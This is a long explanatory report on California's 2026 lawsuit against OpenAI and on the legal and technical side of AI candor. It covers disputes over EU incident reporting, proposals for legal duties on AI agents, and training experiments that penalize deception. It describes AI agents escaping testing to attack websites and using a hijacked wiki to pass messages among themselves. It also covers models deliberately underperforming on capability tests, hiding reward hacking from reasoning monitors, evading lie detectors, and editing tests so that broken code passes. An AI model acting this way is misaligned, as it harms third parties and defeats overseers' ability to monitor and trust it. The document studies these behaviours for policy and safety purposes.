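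The complaint alleges that during testing, OpenAI deliberately left out or removed protections that it builds into the models it releases. In the weeks before the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI allegedly ignored or missed signs that its agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, had already escaped. The state says OpenAI learned of the intrusion only when Hugging Face reported it, days later. The state also accuses OpenAI of failing to set up the continuous monitoring that its Preparedness Framework called for, according to *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), Headwaters Wire's AI-assisted summary of the complaint. A court may therefore have to interpret the framework that the Midas Project and OpenAI disagreed about in February.

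Some of these claims may depend on what the public took OpenAI's assurances to mean. Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, notes that METR has told Congress that many frontier developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they test. If OpenAI did the same, a promise of constant oversight could be literally true even if most readers imagined people watching. That might be a good defense to perjury, but it is weaker under California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits business practices that are likely to deceive the public and does not require proof that the company knew its statement was false.

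The state's complaint also alleges that OpenAI recently told the attorney general's office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The figure is hard to interpret without knowing what the company counted as a loss of control, which could be anything from an attack on another company to an agent briefly reaching a website it was supposed to avoid.

The figure came from OpenAI's own dealings with the state and is now some of the strongest material in the case against the company. Other developers may conclude that they should tell investigators less. Ofcom created a similar problem when it fined TikTok and the owner of OnlyFans, which had both reported their own errors.

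OpenAI defended its openness in a statement to CNBC, quoted in Smalley (2026), *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents, alleging deception*. A spokesperson said the company had published a detailed technical report, commissioned and published an independent one, notified the affected organizations and strengthened its safeguards. The company also said the suit singled it out over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified. The statement, as Smalley quotes it, does not address the figure of 80.

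### Old laws for a new dispute

The complaint's caption cites two legal grounds, neither specific to AI. The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Public nuisance law lets officials sue to end a condition that harms the community, such as a factory's fumes. The state argues that OpenAI's unsafe testing is such a condition.

The caption does not cite SB 53. The state could still rely on it, because a company that breaks another statute may also commit an "unlawful" business practice under the Unfair Competition Law. But the state has reasons to prefer the older laws. SB 53's broadest ban covers only statements about catastrophic risk, and OpenAI could argue that an intrusion in which nobody died does not show that it misled anyone about risks on that scale. The ban on misleading people about a framework fits the case better, but the framework is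 hard to interpret. The good-faith exemption also applies to both bans.

The state is asking for $2,500 per violation from each defendant, far below SB 53's maximum of $1 million. The total depends on what the court counts as a violation. If it counted each of 80 losses of control, the two defendants would together owe $400,000. If it counted each misleading communication with the public, they could owe far more. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of surgical mesh, at $1,250 per violation. A small fine per violation, multiplied across a large audience, can deter public deception more than a large fine for a single statement, though companies will struggle to predict the total.

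### Thin answers to a subpoena

California Attorney General Bonta's office served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena on September 30, having already opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face incident (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). The complaint says OpenAI has answered the state's subpoenas with "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. It accuses the company of refusing to give details of all the incidents it knew about. OpenAI said in a statement that it has engaged constructively with the attorney general's office and will continue to do so.

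OpenAI's thin answers to the subpoena are the part of the case that most resembles obstruction, but the two laws in the caption were not written to punish them. The complaint's introduction presents the answers as evidence that OpenAI is avoiding responsibility, and as a reason the state cannot yet assess the danger or decide what to fix. It does not name a law that they broke. The state might argue that stonewalling an investigation is itself an unfair business practice, but none of the remedies that Smalley lists is specific to the subpoena.

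The main federal obstruction statutes protect federal proceedings, so they do not cover a California investigation. A company that hands over too little information has also not necessarily lied. California usually asks a judge to order the company to comply, and the judge can hold it in contempt if it refuses. Because the company risks punishment only if it then refuses, giving incomplete answers at first may cost it little more than legal fees. It also gains time, during which investigators may not know what to ask for.

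A company may also have legitimate reasons for a thin answer. Besides the usual objections that a request is too broad or seeks legal advice, it may want to withhold security details that could help an attacker. Bonta sued 47 days after serving the September subpoena, and large companies often take longer than that to hand over documents. An outsider cannot tell from the state's account alone whether OpenAI was stonewalling or still negotiating.

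The lawsuit lets the state demand internal documents, question employees under oath and send OpenAI written questions that the company must answer under oath. Unlike a misleading blog post, a lie in those answers could support a perjury charge.

These procedures had barely begun by early December. Defendants in California have 30 days to respond after being served, so OpenAI's formal answer was not due before mid-December. Meanwhile, Bonta has continued to argue his case in public. The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) quotes his November 22 newsletter, which says the company "disregarded red flags".

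### Which incidents Europe had to hear about

The European dispute is about failure to report incidents rather than false statements. The EU AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report "serious incidents" without undue delay to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises them. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, OpenAI reported the Hugging Face intrusion but did not report that its agents had flooded RubyGems, a public software registry, with hundreds of packages in May. OpenAI has not said whether it reported a June breach of an Australian government health portal.

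The institute traces much of the uncertainty to the act's definition of a serious incident. Lawmakers wrote it for AI products with a specific purpose and did not adapt it when they added rules for general-purpose models. To qualify, an incident must lead, directly or indirectly, to at least one of these:

- death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
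- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

Harm to property is the only kind of harm in the act that could plausibly cover the Hugging Face intrusion, and the act seems to use "property" to mean physical objects. So the act, read literally, may not have required OpenAI to report the intrusion.

The Commission reads the duty more broadly. Its guidelines include serious cybersecurity breaches, as does the code of practice that OpenAI signed. One example in the guidelines is a model that copies itself out of a secure environment, which suggests that the model can be the attacker as well as the target. The institute finds this reading persuasive because the reports are meant to tell regulators about dangers they could not otherwise see. But the guidelines do not bind the courts, and the code is voluntary.

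Another difficulty is that the act mainly covers models that a company has placed on the EU market. OpenAI said the model chiefly responsible for the Hugging Face intrusion was an internal one that it did not intend to release. The institute answers that GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released on July 9 during the incident, was also involved. Since an indirect role is enough, Sol could trigger the duty to report, and a useful report would then have to describe the internal model too. This argument would fail if every model involved were internal.

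MLex (2026) reported in September that lawmakers and legal experts were debating whether to update the act after incidents involving OpenAI and Anthropic. The act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. It does not specify what happens when a test meant to be contained spills into the real world.

In another incident, OpenAI agents took over a dormant German wiki for two months and made roughly 18,000 posts, using it to pass messages to one another. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, outside researchers discovered this and OpenAI confirmed it on September 5. Reuters had found that the company's leaders knew weeks before they disclosed it. The Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed a report but would not say when, so outsiders cannot judge whether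 it filed without undue delay, as the act requires. The code of practice sets deadlines of five days for cybersecurity breaches and 15 for serious harm, but it is unclear whether either applies to an incident with no demonstrated harm. According to PYMNTS, OpenAI said the industry had no established standard for disclosing such behavior.

| Incident in 2026 | Did OpenAI report it to the EU? | Main doubt about the duty |
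|---|---|---|
| RubyGems, May | No | Whether a cyberattack by a model counts as a serious incident |
| Australian health portal, June | It has not said | The same |
| Hugging Face, July | Yes | The main model was internal, and nothing physical was damaged |
| German wiki, spring | Yes, on an undisclosed date | Nobody has shown any measurable harm |

A developer that chose the narrow reading of the law and stayed silent would not have lied, and it could defend its choice in good faith. A heavier fine for false statements would not deter that silence. A heavier fine for failing to report might lead companies to report doubtful cases, but they would still be unsure what the law required.

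The Institute for Law & AI would rather clarify the duty and reward companies for reporting. It suggests that the Commission confirm that the duty covers attacks by models and near misses that reveal a materially greater risk. It also raises the idea of a *safe harbor*, which would protect companies from penalties when they report incidents, as in aviation. Under the American aviation program, pilots who promptly report a violation can avoid a penalty, unless the violation was deliberate or criminal. An AI safe harbor would need similar limits, or a developer could knowingly take a serious risk and escape the penalty by reporting it afterward.

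The institute found similar gaps in California, where the governor has ordered officials to recommend changes to SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident. The institute recommends that developers report observable events, such as a model getting around its controls or attacking another computer system, even if no one is hurt. Developers would then have fewer chances to decide that an incident was not serious enough to report.

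It also points out a weakness in SB 53's quarterly summaries on internal models. A developer has to summarize only the assessments it chooses to carry out, so it can tell the state less by assessing less. The institute would replace the summaries with regular reports on specified risks. It would also require developers to maintain reasonable procedures for detecting incidents and to preserve evidence for five years, and would let the state's emergency office compel records and testimony. Those powers would help investigators when a developer's answers lack detail, whereas a broader ban on false statements would not.

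### Other states and the evidence on deterrence

Florida pursued OpenAI before California did. In June 2026 it sued the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman. According to the Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First Nation State Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, the complaint accuses them of falsely assuring users that ChatGPT was safe. Florida can gather some of its evidence from ChatGPT users, whereas California needs OpenAI's records to learn what happened in the company's internal tests. Pennsylvania has joined a coalition of states demanding transparency about the Hugging Face intrusion, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. The headline of Law360's *Calif. AG Latest To Subpoena OpenAI Over Hacking Risks* implies that other authorities subpoenaed OpenAI before Bonta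 did.

These disputes show where candor duties are missing or unclear, but not yet whether penalties make developers more honest. For example, OpenAI promised in September to create a framework for disclosing misaligned behavior, meaning behavior its developers did not intend, and has since created it. The Commission had gained the power to fine developers a month before the promise, but OpenAI was also facing bad publicity and a California investigation, and any of these could have prompted it.

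The number of reports is a poor measure of candor, as it was with the EPA's disclosure policy, because it could also rise if models misbehaved more often. A better measure would be the share of known incidents that developers reported before outsiders found them. Hugging Face discovered the July intrusion and outside researchers discovered the wiki, so in both cases OpenAI's candor was tested only after outsiders knew about the incident.

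## Whether an AI system can bear a legal duty of candor

California is suing OpenAI over what its AI agents did and what the company said about them, but the state could not have sued the agents. Process offenses apply to a person who knows a statement is false and whom a court can punish. An AI model is not a legal person, and scholars disagree about whether it can know or intend anything.

The law has recognized nonhuman persons for about two thousand years. Shruti Rajagopalan, in a paper quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), lists the corporation, the Hindu idol and the river among them. All acted through human officeholders whom the law could "locate, question, prosecute, and replace", but an AI agent sometimes acts with no identifiable person in that role. Rajagopalan argues that legal personhood is neither necessary nor sufficient to solve this problem, and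 that the real issue is enforcement.

Suppose a developer gives a model 50 tasks that involve breaking into computer systems. The model could complete 30 of them but deliberately completes only 3. The developer accurately reports the score to a federal agency and adds that the model lacks the ability to carry out serious attacks, not knowing that this is false.

### Knowledge, intent, punishment and silence

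Juries cannot observe what a defendant knew, so they infer it from evidence. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe et al., 2025) suggests doing the same for AI agents. One possible rule is that a model knows whatever is in its input. Under that rule, a model that read an activity log and then misdescribed it would count as knowing what the log contained. The model's written reasoning is also evidence, since a line about failing a task on purpose would be hard to explain away. But innocent-looking reasoning proves little, because the written steps may not reflect how the model reached its answer. O'Keefe and colleagues also think interpretability research, which studies the internal workings of models, may eventually show whether a model foresaw a consequence.

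Intent is harder to establish. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that an intention is largely a disposition to do things that further a goal and avoid things that frustrate it, which a model could have whether or not it has feelings. Testers could look for such a disposition by presenting the same 50 tasks as routine security work. If the model then completed 30, and the gap persisted over many repetitions, they could fairly say that it holds back on tests. That would not show that it was trying to mislead anyone, because developers train models to refuse harmful requests, and this one might hold back only because the tasks looked harmful.

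*The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) proposes weighing several factors to decide whether AI conduct should count as intentional for a specific legal purpose. A court could then treat the low score as deliberate in a case against the developer without deciding whether the model has a mind.

Punishment is a bigger obstacle because, as Diamantis (2021) notes in *Algorithms Acting Badly*, no court can jail or fine an algorithm. A developer can retrain or delete a model, but the developer bears the loss, and only experiments can show how models respond to penalties. O'Keefe and colleagues would supplement threats with design, borrowing the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig's idea that design can control behavior directly, as a speed bump slows drivers without fining them. The law can require the people who build AI agents to build ones that obey it. A duty of candor would then be a design requirement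 for the model, and the developer would be penalized for failing to meet it.

A model that no court can convict does not need the Fifth Amendment's privilege against self-incrimination. The company that developed the model could not invoke the privilege to justify the model's silence either, because companies do not have it.

There is still a practical reason to let a model decline to answer, since a model that must always answer will sometimes have to guess. In a test, an open refusal is also much less harmful than a faked failure. If the model refused 27 tasks, the testers would know they had not measured its ability, much as the labor board in *Bryson* would have known an answer was missing. A candor rule for models could therefore allow refusals but prohibit faked failures.

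### Duties without rights

O'Keefe and colleagues propose making AI agents *legal actors*, a term they coined for entities that the law treats as able to act and bear duties, whether or not they have rights. The law already does the reverse with children, protecting them without holding them to all the duties of adults. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that an agent can bear a duty if it can reason about legal rules and adjust its behavior to them. They imagine a knife that could sense an impending murder and retract its blade, and say it would be reasonable to require the knife to do so.

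*Law-Following AI* argues that replacing human employees with AI agents that have no legal duties would remove a safeguard. A human employee has no duty to follow an illegal order and can be personally liable for following one. The paper uses the term "AI henchmen" for loyal agents that break the law whenever it serves their users. Such agents might fabricate or destroy evidence, or hide their crimes even from the people they work for. They would also have little reason to testify against those people in exchange for leniency, which would weaken one of the methods Sanchirico favors for exposing concealment.

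O'Keefe and colleagues suggest avoiding the problem of mental states by creating separate offenses for AI, marked with an asterisk, that don't require them. A model might commit "deceptive business practice*" if it made a false statement when a reasonable person with the same information and abilities would have expected harm. A similar "false statement*" offense could cover a model that deleted half of a log and then told an inspector the log was complete. It might not cover the 50 tasks, because a model that fails to break into a system has not stated anything. Lawmakers would have to prohibit deliberate underperformance separately.

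The Institute for Law & AI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* compares actual legal duties with a *fictive* approach, under which an AI agent breaks the law if a human who did the same thing would have broken it. The fictive approach requires no new kind of legal entity. Lawyers can already reason this way about the King of England, whose actions they can call lawful or unlawful even though he may be immune from prosecution.

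The fictive approach works fairly well for the example. An employee who faked a test result, expecting an unsuspecting boss to send it to a federal agency, could be guilty under section 1001, because federal law also punishes people who willfully cause someone else to do the prohibited act. If the model understood that its score would go to the agency and meant to mislead the agency, it did much the same thing.

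The companion piece prefers actual duties, partly because AI agents may soon do things that no human can, such as copying themselves or erasing their own memory. Under the fictive approach, judges would struggle to say how the law would treat a human who did the same. That approach also fails for rules that would apply only to AI, such as a ban on underperforming in tests of dangerous abilities, because a human could not break them.

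*The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) draws on Spanish law for examples of legal actors without full personhood. O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge a far worse precedent in slavery, under which people had legal duties but no rights. They reject it as a model, but wonder whether society could withhold rights from AI agents indefinitely.

The practical objection is more serious for a duty of candor. In some high-stakes settings, O'Keefe and colleagues would require people to show that an agent follows the law before deploying it. But a model that recognizes tests might follow the law only during tests. Regulators would need trustworthy tests to enforce a duty that is itself supposed to make tests more trustworthy.

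### Reasonable care by the people behind the model

Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, argue that the law should not depend on an AI program's state of mind, because today's programs have no intentions in the human sense. They would have the law presume that a program intends the foreseeable results of its actions. Where an offense requires a human to have acted knowingly, they would require the people who design, maintain and use the program to act reasonably. The people and companies behind the program would bear the liability.

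The law normally requires proof of a guilty mind to protect people's liberty and to keep them from staying silent for fear of punishment. Ayres and Balkin's main argument is that there is no reason to extend this protection to a program, because it has no liberty to protect and does not censor itself out of fear. They add that people should not be able to lower their duty of care by using an AI agent in place of a human one.

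In the example, the developer would be at fault only if a reasonable developer would have caught the model holding back, perhaps by comparing its test score with its performance in ordinary work. This standard avoids any argument about what the model knew. It also gives the developer a reason to look for underperformance, which section 1001 does not.

But the argument about fear applies to the model's output and not to the developer's report. People write the report, and they could say less if threatened with punishment for careless errors. SB 53 accepts some of that risk, because it exempts false statements only if they were both honest and reasonable. Even a careful developer might also miss underperformance if no known method reliably detects it. The developer would then be protected because it took reasonable care, although the regulator had been misled.

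### Judging the statement and ignoring the motive

*Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt et al., 2021) proposes judging what an AI system says without asking what it believed or intended. The proposed standard prohibits *negligent falsehoods*, statements that are unacceptably likely to be false and that an AI system could feasibly have recognized as such. Applying it would involve considering what information the system had and how well AI systems of the time understood the subject.

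Evans and colleagues prefer this to a rule that a system must say only what it believes. Under that rule, a system that gained from a falsehood could comply by coming to believe it, and a developer could train it to do so. Beliefs are also hard to locate in a system with many parts. They compare this to a company spokesperson who sincerely repeats something her colleagues know is false. People might say the company lied, even though the spokesperson did not.

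The model in the example would have stated a negligent falsehood if it told testers that a program had no security flaws when it could easily have found one, but not if it simply failed the task. Testers could narrow this gap by asking whether it had tried its best. Evans and colleagues call such follow-up questioning *truthfulness amplification*. It resembles what a lawyer should do under *Bronston* after hearing an evasive answer, and a model can answer a thousand such questions. But testers can check a model's claims about its own effort only indirectly, at least until they have reliable ways to examine its internal workings.

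Evans and colleagues would hold the developer responsible for a falsehood if it failed to build a robustly truthful system, or the user if the user caused the falsehood. If an outside source misled the system, probably nobody should be penalized. A developer that acted in good faith could therefore still be liable for its model's false answer.

However, they see less need for the standard when a system talks only to its own developer. Exempting such systems would leave out many of the tests that matter most for candor, because developers pass the results on to regulators. The standard covers only what the AI system says, so a developer's own false conclusion would need a separate rule.

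### Attributing the falsehood to the company

*The Problem of Algorithmic Corporate Misconduct* (Diamantis, Oxford Law Blogs, 2019) explains why a company's liability for its employees' crimes often does not extend to its algorithms. An algorithm is not an employee and has no mental state in law. If no employee had the required knowledge or purpose, the company did not have it either. Diamantis worries that companies will automate too early to avoid liability. For example, a developer might let a model write its safety reports so that no human author would know about a false claim.

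Courts have sometimes found that a company knew something no single employee knew. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a customer repeatedly used several checks at once to withdraw more than $10,000 in cash, and the bank failed to report the withdrawals to the government. The trial judge told the jury that if one employee knew one part of the reporting requirement, a second knew another and a third knew the rest, the bank knew all of it. The appeals court approved the instruction because large companies divide knowledge among their staff, and it upheld the bank's conviction on 31 felony counts.

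Even under the collective-knowledge doctrine, the jury could convict the bank only if it also found that the bank had acted willfully, either through an employee or through "flagrant organizational indifference" to its duties. There was also evidence that one head teller knew the withdrawals were reportable and chose not to report one because the man was "a good customer".

In *USA v. Science Applications Intl* (2010), a False Claims Act case, the D.C. Circuit rejected a similar instruction and ordered a new trial. Crowell & Moring's *"Collective Knowledge" Rejected* (2010) quotes the court's objection to "piecing together scraps of innocent knowledge" from different officials. The objection is stronger for lies than for failures to report, because a company with a duty to report can reasonably be required to gather what its employees know, while a lie normally requires someone who knows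 the statement is false.

Even the broad version of the doctrine does not cover the good-faith developer, because it combines only what employees know, and here no employee knows any part of the truth. Diamantis would close this gap by treating a company that uses an algorithm in an employee's role as if an employee had behaved the same way. *Employed Algorithms* (Diamantis 2022) applies this idea to algorithms that a company substantially controls and benefits from.

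Vicarious liability works well for a model that drafts a safety report and invents a passing score, since it is doing an employee's job. It works less well for a model that is itself being tested and secretly holds back. The developer can retrain the model and benefits from the false result, because it may be able to release the model sooner. But a model that does this is at least partly outside the developer's control. Diamantis (2023), in *Vicarious Liability for AI*, lists criteria that a good rule should meet and finds that most available rules fail to meet them.

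### When the developer has warning signs

The table shows who would have broken a duty in the example, and how the answer would change if the developer, before sending the report, had clear signs that the model was holding back.

| Approach | The model | The developer, with no warning | The developer, after clear warning signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 1001 today | Has no duty | No breach | Breach if someone responsible for the report knew or deliberately avoided knowing |
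| Actual duties for AI | Breach if the duty covers faked failures | Possible breach of a duty to design a law-following model | Stronger case for a breach |
| Fictive approach | Breach only by analogy with a human | No breach | As under section 1001 |
| Ayres and Balkin | Has no duty of its own | Breach only if reasonable care would have caught the problem | Probable breach |
| Evans and colleagues | Breach if it stated a negligent falsehood | Responsible for that falsehood, unless the test is exempt | The same |
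| Diamantis | Has no duty of its own | Liable if the model was doing an employee's job | The same, plus liability for what employees knew |

Under current law, a company's liability depends heavily on who saw the warning signs. Suppose one engineer sees the model break into a practice network during ordinary work, and another notices that its reasoning often mentions being tested. A third employee, who knows neither fact, writes the report. None of the three has lied. A court that followed *Bank of New England* might combine what they knew, but prosecutors would still have to prove that the company acted willfully. A court that followed the D.C. Circuit's reasoning would probably acquit the company.

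If the first engineer tells the author about the break-in and the author sends the report unchanged, this becomes an ordinary false-statement case. If managers tell staff not to compare test scores with ordinary performance because they fear the result, prosecutors could argue that the managers deliberately avoided the truth. If the staff never thought to compare them, the company was careless. Carelessness is not enough for section 1001, but the company could lose the good-faith exemption under SB 53.

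A rule that depends on whether developers saw warning signs gives them a reason not to look for any. A regulator could reduce that incentive by specifying the checks in advance. For instance, it could require developers to run the same tasks in a test and in an ordinary setting, keep both logs and report any large gap. A developer that skipped the comparison would then be in breach of a duty, regardless of what it knew about the model.

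If the developer learns of the break-in a month after the report goes out, it is in much the same position as Boeing after Forkner's discovery about MCAS. Only a duty to correct earlier reports would make its silence a violation. If it repeats the old conclusion to the agency, it makes a new false statement.

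## What experiments on AI models show about penalizing deception

Training is the closest equivalent to a legal sanction for an AI model. In *reinforcement learning*, a model attempts a task many times and a scorer, usually another program, grades the attempts. The developer then adjusts the model to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely and attempts like the low-scoring ones less likely, so a low score for deception acts as a kind of penalty. In experiments published since 2025, such penalties made some models more honest and taught others to hide what they were doing.

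### How training differs from a legal threat

Legal penalties work mostly by deterrence. An executive who knows that faking a test log carries up to twenty years in prison may decide not to do it, so the penalty can work without anyone going to prison. In training, a penalty changes the model only after the model has produced a deceptive answer and the scorer has caught it, and the model does not need to know that the penalty exists.

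A company that gets away with a false report keeps the profit and may decide to try again. But if a scorer misses a model's lie and gives it a high score, training itself rewards the lie and makes it more likely next time.

### A detector that catches most lies

Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, tested how accurate the scorer has to be. They built about 65,000 examples in which a model has background facts that a user asks about. In one, an app has recommended unsuitable content to children, and the chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual has happened. The model can admit the incident or deny it.

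Cundy and Gleave used 5 percent of the examples to train a lie detector that reads the model's internal activity. They then trained models with a scoring system that gave 2 points for a lie the detector missed, 1 point for the truth, and minus 1 point for a lie it caught. The scores represent the preferences of human raters who prefer a reassuring lie unless something alerts them to it.

An undetected lie scores 2 points, a detected lie scores −1, and the truth scores 1. If the detector catches a fixed share d of lies, the average lie scores 2(1 − d) − d, or 2 − 3d, which is less than the truth scores once d is above one third. A detector that catches 57 percent of lies should therefore be enough to favor honesty, since the average lie would score 0.29. But the model trained with that detector lied in 93 percent of its responses. With a detector that caught 95 percent of lies, the model lied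 in 8 percent of its responses. The lying rate fell abruptly at a detection rate of around 70 to 75 percent.

The calculation fails because the share changes during training. The training method, GRPO, generates several answers to each question and strengthens those that score above the group's average, so it gradually favors the kinds of lies that the detector misses. The 57 percent applies to the lies in the original examples, and few of the trained model's lies resembled those. Similarly, the invented company in the deterrence section paid to hide what it had done, which lowered a probability that the lawmakers had treated as fixed.

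Models had less opportunity to learn this when Cundy and Gleave used DPO, which trains a model on a fixed set of paired answers instead of its own attempts. Deception then stayed below 25 percent at realistic detection rates. Penalizing the model for drifting from a fairly honest starting version also helped. At a detection rate of about 70 percent, a strong drift penalty pushed deception toward zero, while with a weak one about 90 percent of responses were undetected lies.

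The exact thresholds probably don't carry over to frontier models. The largest model in the experiment had only 8 billion parameters, and a formula stood in for the human raters. Cundy and Gleave think larger models could be easier or harder to train for honesty, because detectors become more accurate as models grow, but larger models may also need fewer examples to learn which lies the detectors miss.

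### Penalties on written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this reasoning sometimes reveals a plan to cheat. In 2025, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI tried to prevent such cheating by using a monitor to penalize reasoning that showed an intention to commit *reward hacking*. Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing the task as intended. According to Cundy and Gleave's summary, the model's reasoning changed to avoid triggering the monitor. Researchers call this "obfuscated reward hacking".

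Google later ran a version of the experiment by accident. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for shortcuts also applied to the written reasoning. According to the passage that Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, hacking-related terms became 61 percent less frequent during training, while features of the solutions associated with hacking became 26 percent more common. The share of hacks that the model failed to mention rose from 11.2 percent at the start to 36.4 percent by the end.

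Suppose the number of hacks also rose by 26 percent. For every 100 hacks at the start, about 11 silent and 89 open, there would be 126 at the end, about 46 silent and 80 open. Silent hacks would have roughly quadrupled, while open ones would have fallen by about a tenth. An overseer who tracked only the model's vocabulary would have thought the problem had shrunk by more than half.

In a comparable run where the scorer could no longer see the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning hacking, though one small run cannot show how large the effect would be elsewhere.

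Reasoning can become misleading even if no penalty targets it. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reproduces earlier Anthropic experiments with openly available models. When the training included a penalty for drifting from the original model, the model learned to hack but wrote reasoning about solving the problem. The same kind of penalty kept models honest in Cundy and Gleave's experiments. A plausible explanation is that the penalty preserves the original model's habit of writing like someone who is trying to solve the problem, while the reward for hacking changes what the model does. Models trained without the drift penalty, however, misbehaved more outside the original tasks.

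### How far the legal regress carries over

Sanchirico's regress is the prediction that penalties for concealment will encourage people to hide the concealment too. The AI results are similar in that penalizing visible misconduct led to misconduct that was harder to see. Google's run more closely resembles another problem he describes, in which companies stop writing things down.

The parallel is weak on motive, though. Sanchirico's offender weighs the burden of hiding against the penalty and decides to hide, but the passage about Google's run doesn't show that the model planned to conceal anything. If a scorer penalizes certain words, training will make those words rarer even in a model with no concept of being monitored.

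The experiments also show only one step of the regress. None of these researchers penalized the hiding itself and then measured whether the model hid that too.

Developers also have options that prosecutors lack. They can go back to a copy of the model from before the penalty and train it differently. They can also keep one monitor out of training and use it only to check the result, as Cundy and Gleave recommend. Because that monitor never affects the training scores, the model cannot learn from them how to evade it. This protection weakens if the developer keeps changing the training until the monitor stops finding problems, because the monitor's findings then shape the model.

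### When nobody scores honesty

A developer could avoid teaching concealment by not scoring honesty at all, but the model's honesty would then depend partly on chance. In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) trained small models on a puzzle in which the solver must combine four given numbers arithmetically to reach a target. The models had already learned to admit when an attempt failed, and the further training rewarded only correct solutions.

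Feng and colleagues repeated the same training 20 times. The model solved between 34 and 49 percent of the puzzles in each run, but the share of its failures that it admitted ranged from 26 to 90 percent. It falsely claimed success in 9 to 28 percent of failures, depending on the run. Ten runs ended above the starting model's rate of admission and ten below, so the training did not consistently reduce honesty.

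Very small differences in training changed the outcome. Feng and colleagues split the same training calculation into batches of different sizes, which should introduce only tiny rounding errors, yet the rate of admission ranged from 19 to 85 percent. In another test, they saved a model halfway through training and continued from that point ten times, changing only the randomness in its later attempts. The final rate ranged from 11 to 88 percent. This was the widest spread in eight such tests, and most were much narrower.

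The use of a polite phrase was unstable in the same way. When the training examples included "Thanks for the question" with no rule about when to use it, its frequency after further training ranged from zero to 90 percent. When a marker in the prompt indicated whether to use the phrase, 19 of 20 runs followed the rule perfectly at the end. This suggests that admission was unstable because the training did not specify when to admit failure, rather than because models find it especially hard to do so.

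Scoring only the result can also penalize honesty indirectly. A failed attempt gets a low score, and training then makes every part of it less likely, including the sentence that admits the failure. Feng and colleagues shielded that sentence from the low score in three pairs of runs, and the admission rate rose by an average of 19 percentage points. But in larger tests, shielding did not reliably make the runs more consistent. A drift penalty on failed answers only did help, though it made the smaller models worse at the puzzles.

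These results mean that a regulator may learn little about a retrained version of a model from an honesty test on another version, even if the developer used the same procedure and the new version solves just as many problems.

### Paying for honesty that a checker can confirm

Some lies are impossible for a scorer to catch and therefore to penalize, but a developer can still reward true statements that a checker can confirm. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) worked out how large that reward has to be in *Honesty Is a Race*.

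In one task, a model reads a short program and labels it "correct" or "buggy". It can prove a bug by giving an input that makes the program fail. Ordinary tests cannot prove that a program is correct, so the answer "correct" always gets b points, even when it is wrong. The answer "buggy" gets r points if the input works and nothing if it does not. When the program is buggy, the model can bluff by answering "correct" and get b points for certain, or try to prove the bug and get r points with probability p.

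To a first approximation, honesty survives if pr is greater than b, meaning that the chance of giving a working input times the reward for a proven bug exceeds the reward for a bluff. One of the coding models gave a working input in 73.5 percent of its attempts before this training, so the reward for a proven bug had to be at least 1.36 times the reward for a bluff. A moderate reward for honesty is enough here even though the chance of exposing a lie is zero. In the earlier model of deterrence, the penalty a regulator needs grows without limit as that chance approaches zero.

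Bottman and Oblomkov tested the rule in seven settings covering code, logic puzzles and school mathematics. No run above the threshold ended in a collapse of honesty, which they defined as honest answers in at most 20 percent of the cases where bluffing was advantageous.

They also compared a real checker with a lottery that rewarded honest answers at random. The lottery gave rewards at the rate the starting model's proofs would have passed the checker, so the average reward was the same at first. At a payoff slightly below the threshold, all four runs with the checker lost much of their honesty and then recovered, ending 68 to 85 percent honest. All four runs with the lottery collapsed. Better proofs increased the model's reward under the checker but not under the lottery.

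Rewarding honesty too heavily caused a different failure. When the expected reward for trying to prove a bug was three times the reward for bluffing, the two coding models called correct programs correct only 45 and 52 percent of the time. When it was twice the reward for bluffing, they did about as well on those programs as before training.

This failure shows that training works very differently from a legal incentive. A false report of a bug in a correct program was never rewarded, because no input could prove it, so a person who understood the rules would have had no reason to make one. The models made false reports anyway because they applied what they had learned from buggy programs to correct ones. A regulator that offers a generous penalty reduction for confessions may get trivial confessions, but it is unlikely to get many from companies that know they did nothing wrong.

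In one of the logic tasks, Bottman and Oblomkov also examined the internal activity of a model whose honesty had collapsed. They could still recover the correct answer from that activity, using a simple detector fitted before the training. The model had not lost the information, so "bluffing" fairly describes what it did. O'Keefe and colleagues hope interpretability research will eventually provide this kind of evidence about what a model knows.

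### Rewarding a confession

OpenAI's confession training, which it described in December 2025, rewards admissions directly. According to the summary in *Split Personality Training* (2026), the model gives its main answer and then writes a separate confession about what it did. The confession is scored for honesty, regardless of how well the model did the task. If a model asked to repair a program instead changes the tests so that the broken program passes, admitting this earns a high confession score and does not lower the task score. The summary reports that the confessions seldom missed misbehavior.

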